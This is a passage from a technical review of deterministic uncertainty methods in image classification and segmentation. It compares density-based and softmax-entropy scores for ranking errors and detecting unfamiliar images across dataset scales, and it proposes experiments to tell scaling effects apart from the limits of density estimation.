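NatPN and DUE both improved on CIFAR-100 when the encoder and head could have different learning rates. According to the table of settings, the learning rate of NatPN's head was 500 times that of its encoder, while DUE used one rate for both parts. The appendix text swaps the two methods' settings. In either case, one method used equal rates, so its improvement probably came from a better rate and not from separating the two.

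Charpentier and colleagues also compared training only the head, with the encoder fixed, with training both. In some runs they reset the last layer and retrained it. The table shows NatPN's results with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The Brier scores are multiplied by 100, and the AUROCs are for OOD detection, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Parts trained | Accuracy, % | Brier score | AUROC, class entropy | AUROC, density |
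|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 72.0 | 42.2 | 0.751 | 0.535 |
| Head only, last layer reset | 71.8 | 41.0 | 0.746 | 0.619 |
| Encoder and head | 71.1 | 41.1 | 0.752 | 0.639 |
| Encoder and head, last layer reset | 71.6 | 40.8 | 0.754 | 0.690 |

Joint training mainly improves the density. It hardly changes accuracy or class entropy, and DUE, which has no density, performs almost equally well either way (0.747 and 0.748).

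One of the five sets inflates the density's averages because it consists of house numbers with pixel values far outside the normal range, which every version detects perfectly. Without that set, the density averages 0.419 when only the head is trained, which is worse than chance, and 0.549 after joint training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it reaches only 0.289 after joint training, so it usually scores the portraits as more familiar than CIFAR-100's own test images.

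DDU and MIR fit their densities after training the network, the approach that did worst here. This may explain some of their poor results in 2022, although DDU's developers got good detection results this way.

The choice of density model matters even more. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced a simple normalizing flow with a more flexible one, the density's AUROC rose from 0.510 to 0.729. NatPN's Brier score improved from 52.3 to 43.4, while accuracy rose by only half a point. A density score can evidently look useless because the density model fits badly, even if the features would support a better score.

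### What the Brier score shows about pretraining

The largest improvements came from pretraining. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, replacing CIFAR-100 pretraining with ImageNet pretraining lowered NatPN's Brier score from 34.32 to 23.67 and raised its accuracy from 76.31% to 84.22%. The same change lowered DUE's Brier score from 36.89 to 28.09 and raised its accuracy from 76.38% to 82.42%.

This looks like much better calibration, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose a network with accuracy $a$ gives every prediction a confidence of exactly $a$ and spreads the remaining probability thinly over the other classes. It is perfectly calibrated. Each right prediction adds about $(1-a)^2$ to its Brier score, and each wrong one adds about $a^2$ for the chosen class and 1 for the true class, so the average is

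$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)(1+a^2) = 1 - a^2.$$

At NatPN's two accuracies this gives 41.8 and 29.1, again multiplied by 100. The imaginary network's Brier score therefore falls by 12.7 although its calibration is perfect both times. NatPN's actual improvement was 10.65, so accuracy alone could account for all of it. (The formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the square. By that formula the imaginary network would improve by 14.0, which leads to the same conclusion.)

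The table compares NatPN with this imaginary network for different encoders. A lower ratio means that NatPN's probabilities are better than we would expect from its accuracy alone. The last three encoders were apparently also pretrained on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Accuracy, % | Brier score | $1-a^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 78.45 | 30.16 | 38.5 | 0.78 |
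| ResNet-50 | 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.25 | 44.69 | 54.8 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 76.31 | 34.32 | 41.8 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.22 | 23.67 | 29.1 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 80.31 | 33.69 | 35.5 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | ImageNet | 88.43 | 17.08 | 21.8 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | ImageNet | 87.99 | 18.48 | 22.6 | 0.82 |

For the ResNet-50, the ratio hardly depends on the kind of pretraining. DUE's ratio is between 0.86 and 0.89 with any of the three kinds, but 1.00 without pretraining. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50 improves the probabilities by more than the accuracy explains, but the newer architectures improve them little beyond what their higher accuracy explains. DUE's ratio with a Swin-T (0.95) is almost as bad as with a ResNet-18 (0.97).

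The ratio still does not separate calibration from the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. Berta and colleagues separate the two by recalibrating a model on held-out data and measuring how much its Brier score improves, but Charpentier and colleagues did not recalibrate their networks.

For NatPN, comparing ImageNet pretraining with CIFAR-100 pretraining also overstates the benefit of ImageNet pretraining. A ResNet-50 with no pretraining, trained jointly with NatPN's head for 200 epochs instead of 20, did slightly better than one pretrained on CIFAR-100. With DUE, the network without pretraining did clearly worse, with an accuracy of 72.4% against 76.4%. Pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100 gave the worst results for both methods, even though the network then trained on the whole dataset for 200 epochs.

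### Better features help density more than entropy

Pretraining had a clearer effect on OOD detection. The table shows AUROCs for NatPN with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue.

| Unfamiliar images | Class entropy, CIFAR-100 pretraining | Density, CIFAR-100 pretraining | Class entropy, ImageNet pretraining | Density, ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
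| SVHN | 0.818 | 0.657 | 0.893 | 0.920 |
| STL-10 | 0.807 | 0.661 | 0.855 | 0.908 |
| CelebA | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.648 |
| Camelyon | 0.587 | 0.946 | 0.906 | 0.978 |

With CIFAR-100 pretraining, the density trails the entropy by about 0.15 on three of the four sets. With ImageNet pretraining, it leads on all four. A better backbone therefore did more than raise every score here, because it reversed the order of the two scores on the same network. (STL-10 is a slightly unfair test, since its pictures come from ImageNet.)

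The size of the network mattered too. With ImageNet pretraining, the density still trailed the entropy by 0.057 on average in the ResNet-18, but led by 0.041 in the ResNet-50 and by 0.043 in the Swin-T. This is the opposite of what the scaling explanation predicts. But these results are for unfamiliar images, and a density that detects those, such as tissue samples, may not detect misclassified images, such as a cat labeled as a dog.

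### Constraints on the features

Charpentier and colleagues tested remedies for feature collapse by comparing networks without residual connections, ordinary residual networks, and residual networks with spectral normalization, a combination that aims for the bi-Lipschitz property. This combination improved detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but had no clear benefit on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. In their two-dimensional example, the residual connections, which any ResNet already has, provided most of the protection against collapse.

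The constraint also made predictions worse under distribution shift. One test trains a network on ordinary MNIST digits and then switches off one of three colour channels in the test images. A network that must preserve differences in colour is more likely to make mistakes when the colour changes, even though colour is irrelevant to the digit.

Reconstruction, which MIR uses to prevent feature collapse, did no better. It helped a little on MNIST but not on harder datasets, and the features in the two-dimensional example still collapsed. On CIFAR, the reconstructed images lost much of their detail. Postels and colleagues likewise saw the clearest benefit from MIR's regularization on MNIST. If these remedies stop working on harder images, then the protection against collapse fails to scale, though the uncertainty score itself may not.

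More features generally helped, especially for NatPN. PostNet had needed ten features or fewer to train stably, whereas NatPN used 64 on CIFAR and 128 on Camelyon. NatPN became numerically unstable on Camelyon when the number grew too large. The limit on features therefore seems to depend at least partly on the design of the head.

Changing the kernel of DUE's Gaussian process prior made little difference. Across five kernels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 71.7% to 71.9%, and the Brier score from 41.2 to 43.1.

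### Error ranking and calibration on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* compares DUMs with an ordinary network on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The researchers left out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. They started every other method from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs. The ordinary network reached 78.5% accuracy. For methods that predict a distribution over class probabilities, such as SNGP, the researchers tried up to fourteen ways of computing the score and reported the best.

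On uncorrupted ImageNet images, most methods ranked errors with an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. The exceptions that the researchers name don't include SNGP, with or without spectral normalization. SNGP had led softmax entropy by 0.051 on CIFAR-10-C, so its advantage seems to have mostly disappeared on ImageNet, though the CIFAR-10-C images were corrupted. The named exceptions also don't include a head trained specifically to predict whether the network is right, which suggests that the class probabilities of a well-trained network are hard to improve on.

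PostNet and evidential deep learning (EDL), in which the network directly outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, both ranked errors considerably better than the ordinary network. But both were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. PostNet ran on ImageNet, although Postels and colleagues had found it too unstable for segmentation.

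The benchmark uses DDU's density only for OOD detection and ranks errors by whichever other score works best, so a DDU result close to the ordinary network's is not evidence for or against the density.

Mahalanobis distance, the one feature-space score that the benchmark tests on errors, fails to separate right predictions from wrong ones. This supports the estimate explanation at a realistic scale. However, the researchers had trained this version to detect corrupted images, rather than errors, by combining distances from several layers.

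The methods rank differently on calibration. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation greatly reduced the expected calibration error, although they were no better than the ordinary network at ranking errors. Both use held-out labelled images. DDU's procedure also includes temperature scaling, so good calibration would not be evidence that its density estimate works.

### Density with a thousand classes

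DDU's density was the worst of all the scores at telling ordinary ImageNet images from moderately corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. DDU's developers had found it better than SNGP and softmax entropy at the same kind of task on CIFAR-10. This density score therefore does seem to get worse with scale.

The number of images per class may be part of the reason. DDU fits a Gaussian to each class. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class must have at least 2,049 images for its covariance matrix to be invertible. ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, so the Gaussians are not defined without smoothing or compression. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, which avoids this problem with 2,048 features.

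Mahalanobis distance avoids this by using one matrix for all classes, and it detected the corrupted images best. But the researchers had trained it on exactly those corruptions, and it lost its advantage when they made the corruption one level more severe.

### What larger datasets do to every score

On CIFAR-10, the scores became worse at ranking errors as corruption lowered the network's accuracy. On ImageNet, AUROC stayed almost constant for the ordinary network and every other method except Mahalanobis distance, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The larger dataset therefore seems to have made all the scores based on class outputs more robust, without helping DUMs catch up with softmax.

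The methods also rank differently on the two datasets. On nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was 0.5 or less, so the small-image experiments of 2022 are a poor guide to which method will do best on larger images.

### How epistemic is an ensemble's score?

In the benchmark, mutual information does not isolate epistemic uncertainty well, so the success of ensembles scored by it is weaker evidence that a purely epistemic score can rank errors well. The researchers computed the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty for twelve methods, including ensembles and SNGP. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Using the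 disagreement between human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty, the researchers estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet to be no more than 0.45.

An ensemble's mutual information may therefore rank errors well partly because it also responds to ambiguity. Mahalanobis distance does not respond to ambiguity, as it was uncorrelated with the annotators' disagreement. Almost all other scores had a rank correlation with that disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46. The Mahalanobis result fits the reply of DDU's developers, who never expected density to identify ambiguous images. It also supports the estimate explanation, because a score that does not respond to ambiguity will miss many errors on any dataset.

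### Birds, dogs and frozen features

Ni and colleagues compare against softmax on three datasets of intermediate size. CUB-200-2011 covers 200 bird species, Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds, and TinyImageNet contains small images from 200 ImageNet classes. Every network in the table is a ResNet-50, trained separately for each method. The values are areas under the precision–recall curve, rescaled so that a random ordering scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

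| Dataset | Training images | Largest softmax probability | NatPN | PostNet | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 5,394 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 10,800 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| TinyImageNet | 95,000 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Softmax beats both DUMs on every dataset. PostNet's deficit stays about the same, while NatPN's grows from 0.06 to 0.16 on TinyImageNet. NatPN's accuracy also falls further behind there (43.8% against 58.3%), so the whole network, not just the uncertainty score, seems to have trained worse. DUQ fails almost completely, with accuracies of 1.6% on the birds, 12.9% on the dogs and 6.7% on TinyImageNet.

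The results also include EDL and DAEDL, a variant of EDL that fits a Gaussian density to the features after training. Comparing the two gives an idea of the effect of adding a density.

| Dataset | Classes | EDL | DAEDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

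DAEDL ranks errors slightly better than EDL with ten classes and worse with a hundred or more. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to interpret because EDL was far less accurate than DAEDL (46% against 66%), but on Stanford Dogs both were about 53% accurate. The two methods may differ in more than the density, so these results are only moderate evidence that using a density does more harm as the number of classes grows.

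Ni and colleagues, who propose the method DAPPr, kept the backbone frozen for ImageNet itself, so its weights did not change during training. The backbone was a vision transformer from 2022, pretrained as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of pictures. For each method, they trained only two added layers and the method's own output.

| Method | Accuracy, % | Area as reported, % | Rescaled area |
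|---|---|---|---|
| NatPN | 60.2 | 90.6 | 0.76 |
| EDL | 49.9 | 90.3 | 0.81 |
| DAPPr | 63.4 | 91.4 | 0.77 |

With the same frozen features, NatPN is nearly level with DAPPr, whereas on TinyImageNet it trailed by 0.23. Training the encoder may therefore have caused much of NatPN's trouble on TinyImageNet, and a good pretrained backbone removes that difficulty. The table has no softmax network, so it can't show whether the gap to softmax also closed. It also doesn't test NatPN's density on errors, because NatPN's confidence here comes from its class probabilities. DAEDL would have been a more direct test, but it failed with numerical errors on ImageNet.

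## How to separate the two explanations

Most studies so far change several things at once when they move to a larger task, so a DUM can fall behind softmax entropy for reasons unrelated to size. The results of Postels and colleagues illustrate the problem. The table adds rAULC to the earlier comparison of AUROC gaps, in which a negative number means the DUM ranks errors worse than softmax entropy.

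| Method and measure | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, AUROC | +0.051 | +0.026 | +0.018 | −0.001 |
| SNGP, rAULC | +0.058 | +0.027 | +0.022 | −0.005 |
| MIR, AUROC | +0.008 | −0.036 | −0.086 | −0.110 |
| MIR, rAULC | −0.011 | −0.082 | −0.173 | −0.199 |
| DDU, AUROC | −0.109 | −0.127 | −0.084 | −0.387 |
| DDU, rAULC | −0.267 | −0.257 | −0.195 | −0.856 |

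DDU is already far behind on the smallest task, as the estimate explanation predicts, though a faulty re-implementation would have the same effect. Its rAULC deficit shrinks over the first three test sets. SNGP and MIR fall further behind at every step on both measures, which looks like an effect of scale. Four unrelated numbers would appear in this order by chance only one time in 24, but both methods share a baseline, so their results are not independent evidence.

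The softmax entropy baseline is stronger in segmentation. Its AUROC rose from 0.762 on CIFAR-100-C to 0.854 on CARLA-C. MIR also got better at ranking errors, but its AUROC rose much less, from 0.726 to 0.744.

The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. From CIFAR-10-C to CIFAR-100-C, PostNet's AUROC gap falls from +0.002 to −0.019, but its rAULC gap rises from −0.032 to +0.007.

### What changes between the test sets

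"Scale" here covers the number of classes, the number of features, the image resolution and whether the network outputs one label or a dense map of labels. Model accuracy usually changes along with these variables.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 400 × 640 | 400 × 640 |
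| Predictions per image | 1 | 1 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Features in MIR's density model | probably 100 | probably 100 | 32 | 32 |
| Softmax network on clean images | accuracy 0.882 | accuracy 0.610 | mIoU 0.503 | mIoU 0.422 |
| Backbone | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | DRN-A-50 | DRN-A-50 |
| Shift | 15 corruptions | 15 corruptions | 15 corruptions | Sun and rain |

None of the first four variables rises steadily from left to right. The number of classes goes up and then down, and MIR's density model has fewer features in segmentation than in classification. Resolution and the number of predictions change only once, together with the backbone.

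In the last step, between Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C, SNGP's AUROC gap falls by 0.019 and MIR's by 0.024, which is more than a third of SNGP's total fall and a fifth of MIR's. The two datasets have the same kind of output, the same resolution and matching classes, so the cause must be something else, such as the training images, the kind of shift, the accuracy of the networks or random variation between training runs.

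Each method also has its own network, with its own errors. In segmentation, Postels and colleagues trained the softmax network with the Adam optimizer and SNGP with stochastic gradient descent. They trained MIR with Adam too, but at half the softmax network's learning rate. They list a dropout rate of 0.1 for SNGP and MIR and none for softmax. The gap therefore reflects differences in both the scores and the networks.

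### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an experiment changes one scale variable and keeps everything else the same. Let $s$ be the size of the task, with $s = 0$ for the smallest version, and let $g$ be the AUROC of the DUM minus that of softmax entropy. The simplest model is a straight line,

$$g(s) = a + b\,s.$$

The scaling explanation predicts that $a$ is close to zero and $b$ is negative, while the estimate explanation predicts that $a$ is negative and $b$ is close to zero. If both are negative, both causes contribute, and comparing $a$ with $b\,s$ shows which contributes more at a given size.

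A negative $b$ can also come from a better baseline. Larger tasks may contain more errors that entropy detects easily, such as errors along object edges. Density's AUROC would then stay level while the gap between it and entropy's widened. This would fit the estimate explanation better, since density would lack information about those errors at any task size. One should therefore report both AUROCs as well as their difference.

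The true relationship may be nonlinear. For example, a density model may work well until the number of features exceeds the number of images per class, then fail abruptly.

### Several scores from one frozen network

The easiest way to remove differences between networks is to use only one. Train a classifier, freeze its weights, run every test image through it once and save the features and logits. All of the following scores then apply to the same predictions and the same errors:

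- the softmax entropy
- the density of the features under a Gaussian mixture
- the entropy of the class probabilities that the same mixture gives by Bayes' rule

This needs little extra computation, and the DDU implementation in *probly* already provides the first two.

Comparing density with the class entropy from the mixture shows whether density discards information that the features contain, as it did in the 2020 experiment on Cityscapes. If both scores do badly, the problem is in the features or the fitted mixture. If the estimate explanation is right, density should do badly and class entropy should do well, even on CIFAR-10. If the scaling explanation is right, both should do well on CIFAR-10 and get worse on larger tasks. The 2020 experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because it did not repeat the comparison at several sizes.

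To see how much the result depends on the test images, one can resample them with replacement many times and recompute the difference between the scores each time. In segmentation, one should resample whole images, because neighbouring pixels tend to share errors. One must also repeat the experiment with several trained networks, since resampling does not capture the variation between training runs.

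An ordinary network has no special protection against feature collapse, so a developer of DUMs could object that the comparison is unfair. To address this, one can compute every score on a network trained as a DUM as well. Comparing scores within each network shows the effect of the score, and comparing the same score across networks shows the effect of the training. SNGP's output layer makes its own predictions, so one should compare its Dempster–Shafer score with the softmax entropy of the same SNGP network.

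Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, come close to this design. They rank test inputs so that people can label the likely errors first, and they use existing networks without further training. Their method, DuFP, finds the distance $r_c$ from an input's features to a near neighbour among the training examples of class $c$. If $\hat c$ is the predicted class, $c^*$ is its strongest competitor and all classes are equally common, its two scores reduce to

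$$\log s_{\text{amb}} = d\,(\log r_{\hat c} - \log r_{c^*}), \qquad \log s_{\text{atyp}} = d \log r_{\hat c} + \text{constant},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The ambiguity score $s_{\text{amb}}$ compares two classes. The atypicality score $s_{\text{atyp}}$ is the inverse of the density under the predicted class. DuFP rescales the two logarithms to a common range and takes a weighted average.

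The study measures ranking by the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is higher when errors come earlier in the list. If a fraction $e$ of the predictions is wrong and no scores are tied, then

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{e}{2} - (1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}),$$

so one can convert its results on clean images to AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | ImageNet-100, transformer |
|---|---|---|
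| Softmax entropy | 0.846 | 0.908 |
| Margin between the two largest probabilities | 0.838 | 0.917 |
| DuFP | 0.859 | 0.921 |

Distances in feature space can therefore rank errors at least as well as class probabilities do, with ten classes and with a hundred. This counts against a general objection to feature space. The contribution of density is less clear, because the main comparison uses only the average of the density and ambiguity scores, and the ambiguity score may account for the gain. DuFP's lead over the better of the other two scores is smaller on ImageNet-100 (0.004) than with ten classes (0.013), but the network and resolution also differ.

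The comparison also includes older scores that measure how unusual an input's features are, and most of them do little better than a random order on images. This is weak evidence against density, because Li, Chen and colleagues converted the scores into a measure of coverage before ranking the inputs. Coverage favours inputs that differ from those already chosen.

In medical imaging, *SegWithU* (2026) adds a small module to a frozen segmentation network. The module produces one map for adjusting the probabilities and another for ranking voxels (3D pixels) by how likely they are to be mislabeled. It does not fit a density for each class, but one could fit these densities to the same frozen features and compare the two methods.

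Networks that start from the same pretrained backbone make different errors if each method then trains the backbone further, as most did on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Sharing a backbone is therefore not enough to separate the two explanations when the methods include further training.

### Changing one scale variable at a time

To estimate $b$, one has to train networks on smaller and larger versions of the same task. Each scale variable needs its own experiment.

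| Variable | A way to change it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | Label CIFAR-100 images with its 20 broad groups or its 100 classes | Accuracy, images per class |
| Number of features | Put a layer of 32, 128 or 512 units before the output layer | How well the features separate the classes |
| Resolution | Shrink the same street photographs before training | Visibility of small objects |
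| Dense output | Predict one class per patch of a photograph or one per pixel | Share of predictions near edges |
| Accuracy | Add noise to the training images | Quality of the features |

If the scaling explanation is right, density should match softmax entropy at first and fall behind as at least one of these variables changes. That variable would also suggest what to fix. A gap that grows with the number of features would suggest a problem with the density model, while a gap that appears only with dense output would suggest a problem with object edges or interpolation. If density trails by the same amount in every version, the estimate explanation is more likely.

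A quick test for dense output, which requires no retraining, is to group the pixels of a segmented image by their distance from the nearest boundary between true classes and compute the AUROCs for each group. If density has a lower AUROC than softmax entropy only near boundaries, edges explain its deficit. A deficit deep inside large objects would need another explanation.

Smith and Ferrie changed the kind of output while keeping the network's weights the same. They compared semantic segmentation with panoptic segmentation, which also tells individual objects apart, such as two cars parked side by side. The benefit of repeated predictions over the plain network was usually smaller in panoptic segmentation. A more complex output can therefore reduce an uncertainty method's benefit even with the same images and weights. The experiment did not include feature densities, so it is unclear whether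 a more complex output would degrade them more than other scores.

Accuracy is the hardest variable to control because it changes whenever the task gets harder. Charpentier and colleagues showed how much this can matter by pretraining NatPN's encoder on CIFAR-100 with and without Gaussian noise in the images, keeping the network, classes and number of images the same.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy, % | OOD detection AUROC, class entropy | OOD detection AUROC, density | Density minus entropy |
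|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.3 | 0.790 | 0.769 | −0.020 |
| Strong noise | 72.5 | 0.687 | 0.735 | +0.049 |

The gap moved by about 0.07 although accuracy fell by less than four points. Some of this may be chance, since the reported variation between runs was 0.02 to 0.04. The test also concerns unfamiliar images rather than errors. But the change is larger than any single step in SNGP's or MIR's AUROC gaps, so a researcher studying the number of classes could easily mistake an effect of accuracy for an effect of scale.

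One could stop training on the easier task as soon as its accuracy matches that of the harder one. But stopping early also changes the features. A better approach is to train several networks of different accuracy at each size and fit

$$g = a + b\,s + c\,q,$$

where $q$ is the accuracy minus a fixed reference value. This requires many training runs. The experiments in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* took about 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics card, and they still do not isolate the size of the dataset, because the researchers used a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

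### Improving the density model

A density score may fail because the density model fits badly. Researchers can test this by keeping the network and its features fixed and fitting increasingly flexible density models, such as one Gaussian per class, several Gaussians per class and a normalizing flow. For each model, they can measure the average log-density of familiar images left out of the fitting and how well the density ranks errors.

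If a better fit makes density rank errors as well as softmax entropy does, the original problem was the fit. This would support the scaling explanation if the fit is poor only on larger tasks, which often have more features or fewer images per class. If error ranking stops improving while density still ranks errors worse than softmax entropy, the estimate explanation is more likely.

Charpentier and colleagues compared normalizing flows in this way, but only for OOD detection. MIR's segmentation model would be a good place to start, because one could fit a larger mixture to more of its features without retraining the network.

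With real features, nobody knows the true density, so one can always argue that a still better model would help. Artificial features avoid this problem:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to real features and treat it as the truth.
2. Draw artificial features and their classes from the mixture.
3. Classify each artificial input as its most probable class, and record the errors.
4. Rank the errors by the entropy of the true class probabilities, by the exact density, and by a density fitted to as many samples as the real training set contains.

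If $A$ is the AUROC of each ranking, the total shortfall of density has two parts:

$$A_{\text{entropy}} - A_{\text{fitted}} = \big(A_{\text{entropy}} - A_{\text{exact}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{exact}} - A_{\text{fitted}}\big).$$

The estimate explanation accounts for the difference between entropy and exact density, which remains even with a perfect model. In the earlier example with one feature and class means of −2 and 2, exact density falls short of entropy by 0.08. Imperfect fitting accounts for the difference between exact and fitted density. Repeating the procedure with more classes or features shows which difference grows.

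Artificial features are simpler than real ones, and a Gaussian model may fit them unrealistically well. They also include no distribution shift unless one draws the test data from a second mixture fitted to the features of corrupted images.

In experiments with real features, average log-densities are comparable only between models of the same features, so they can't be used to compare a model of 32 compressed features with a model of 1,024. A model can also fit better by describing directions irrelevant to the class, which may make the ranking worse. If class entropy from the mixture is one of the scores, it may need a separate mixture because of the objective mismatch that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* describes.

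### Testing what density adds to entropy

Density could rank errors worse than softmax entropy and still be useful if it catches errors that entropy misses, but whether it does cannot be determined from the two AUROCs.

In this invented example, networks A and B each classify 10,000 images and get 2,000 wrong. For simplicity, the scores have only two levels, and "unfamiliar" means low density.

| Entropy | Density | A: images | A: errors | B: images | B: errors |
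|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Familiar | 6,000 | 240 (4%) | 6,300 | 360 (5.7%) |
| Low | Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 700 | 40 (5.7%) |
| High | Familiar | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 1,620 | 864 (53.3%) |
| High | Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,380 | 736 (53.3%) |

In both networks, entropy ranks errors with an AUROC of 0.813 and density with an AUROC of 0.613, so the deficit of 0.200 doesn't distinguish the networks. But network A is four times as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar image with low entropy as on a familiar image with low entropy. In network B, density doesn't help predict errors once the entropy is known. Its AUROC is above 0.5 only because unfamiliar images tend to have high entropy.

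Ranking the four groups by error rate raises the AUROC to 0.841 in network A and leaves it at 0.813 in network B. Suppose a user has checked the 3,000 high-entropy images and has time for 1,000 more. In network A, the user would find 160 errors by choosing the unfamiliar images and about 57 by choosing at random. In network B, the user should expect to find about 57 either way.

With continuous scores, one can fit a logistic regression on labelled images,

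$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = f(H) + \gamma\, u,$$

where $H$ is the softmax entropy, $f$ is a flexible curve and $u$ is the negative log-density. One then checks on other images whether including $u$ improves the predictions. The strong form of the estimate explanation predicts that density adds almost nothing at any scale, as in network B. The scaling explanation predicts a benefit on small tasks that disappears on larger ones. If density adds something at every scale, its information is real, and the mistake is to use it alone.

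The test can mislead in several ways:

- If $f$ is too simple, density may appear to help only because it makes up for a poor use of entropy.
- If the data pools several severities of corruption, density may help only by recognizing the severity. Analysing each severity separately avoids this.
- The right weight for density may depend on the shift. In the earlier example, low density was misleading on ordinary inputs but useful in fog. One should therefore fit the regression on some corruptions and test it on others.

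Some methods combine the two kinds of information. DEUP, which Postels and colleagues mention but did not test, predicts a network's error from a density and an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. *Density-Softmax* (2023) makes the class probabilities more even for unfamiliar inputs. It reports the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error and negative log-likelihood of the methods it compares on CIFAR-100-C. This is promising, but a density that tracked only the severity of corruption could also improve calibration by lowering confidence on badly corrupted images, without identifying which of them the network misclassifies.

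A low correlation between two scores is not enough to separate the explanations either. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* reports a rank correlation of only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary network's uncertainty. The distance therefore contains different information, but that information may have nothing to do with errors.

### Errors and strange objects in the same images

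To test whether good anomaly detection rules out a failure to scale, one has to measure anomaly detection and error ranking with the same network on the same images.

The 2022 results on small images come from the same networks but different images. Among the five DUMs trained on CIFAR-10 with results on both tasks, those that detected SVHN better also tended to rank errors better (rank correlation 0.9), which does not fit the idea that good detection and poor error ranking go together. The four methods with results for CIFAR-100 training show no such agreement. These are too few methods to settle how detection and error ranking are related, especially as DDU's CIFAR-10 results may be faulty.

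A better experiment would paste unfamiliar objects onto labelled street photographs, which keeps the correct labels for the rest of the scene. Each pixel is then familiar and correctly classified, familiar but misclassified, or anomalous. The AUROC for errors compares the misclassified pixels with the correctly classified ones, and the AUROC for anomalies compares the anomalous pixels with the same correctly classified ones. The anomaly test leaves out the misclassified pixels, so high uncertainty on them does not lower its AUROC.

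One would repeat this at several resolutions or with different numbers of classes. The possible results for density include these:

| Anomaly detection as the task grows | Error ranking as the task grows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays good | Poor at every size | Estimate explanation |
| Gets worse | Starts level with softmax entropy, then gets worse | Scaling explanation |
| Stays good | Starts level with softmax entropy, then gets worse | Scaling explanation, for error ranking only |
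| Gets worse | Poor at every size, and worse on larger tasks | Both causes |

The third row would contradict the argument of Postels and colleagues.

The main difficulty is making the anomalies realistic. Density may respond to traces of the pasting, as it seems to have in Fishyscapes, so the experiment should also paste in familiar objects, such as cars from other photographs. If density flags these cars as well, it is responding to the pasting. Real photographs with complete labels would be better, but they are expensive to produce.

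Smith and Ferrie tested the same networks on both failure detection and OOD detection, using pairs of street images that differ only in an added object. One of their methods, which compares predictions across video frames, was exceptionally good at detecting the objects. They attribute this partly to the set-up, since the objects were missing from the earlier frames. They scored whole images, so their results do not show whether the pixels a method marks as strange are the ones the network mislabels.
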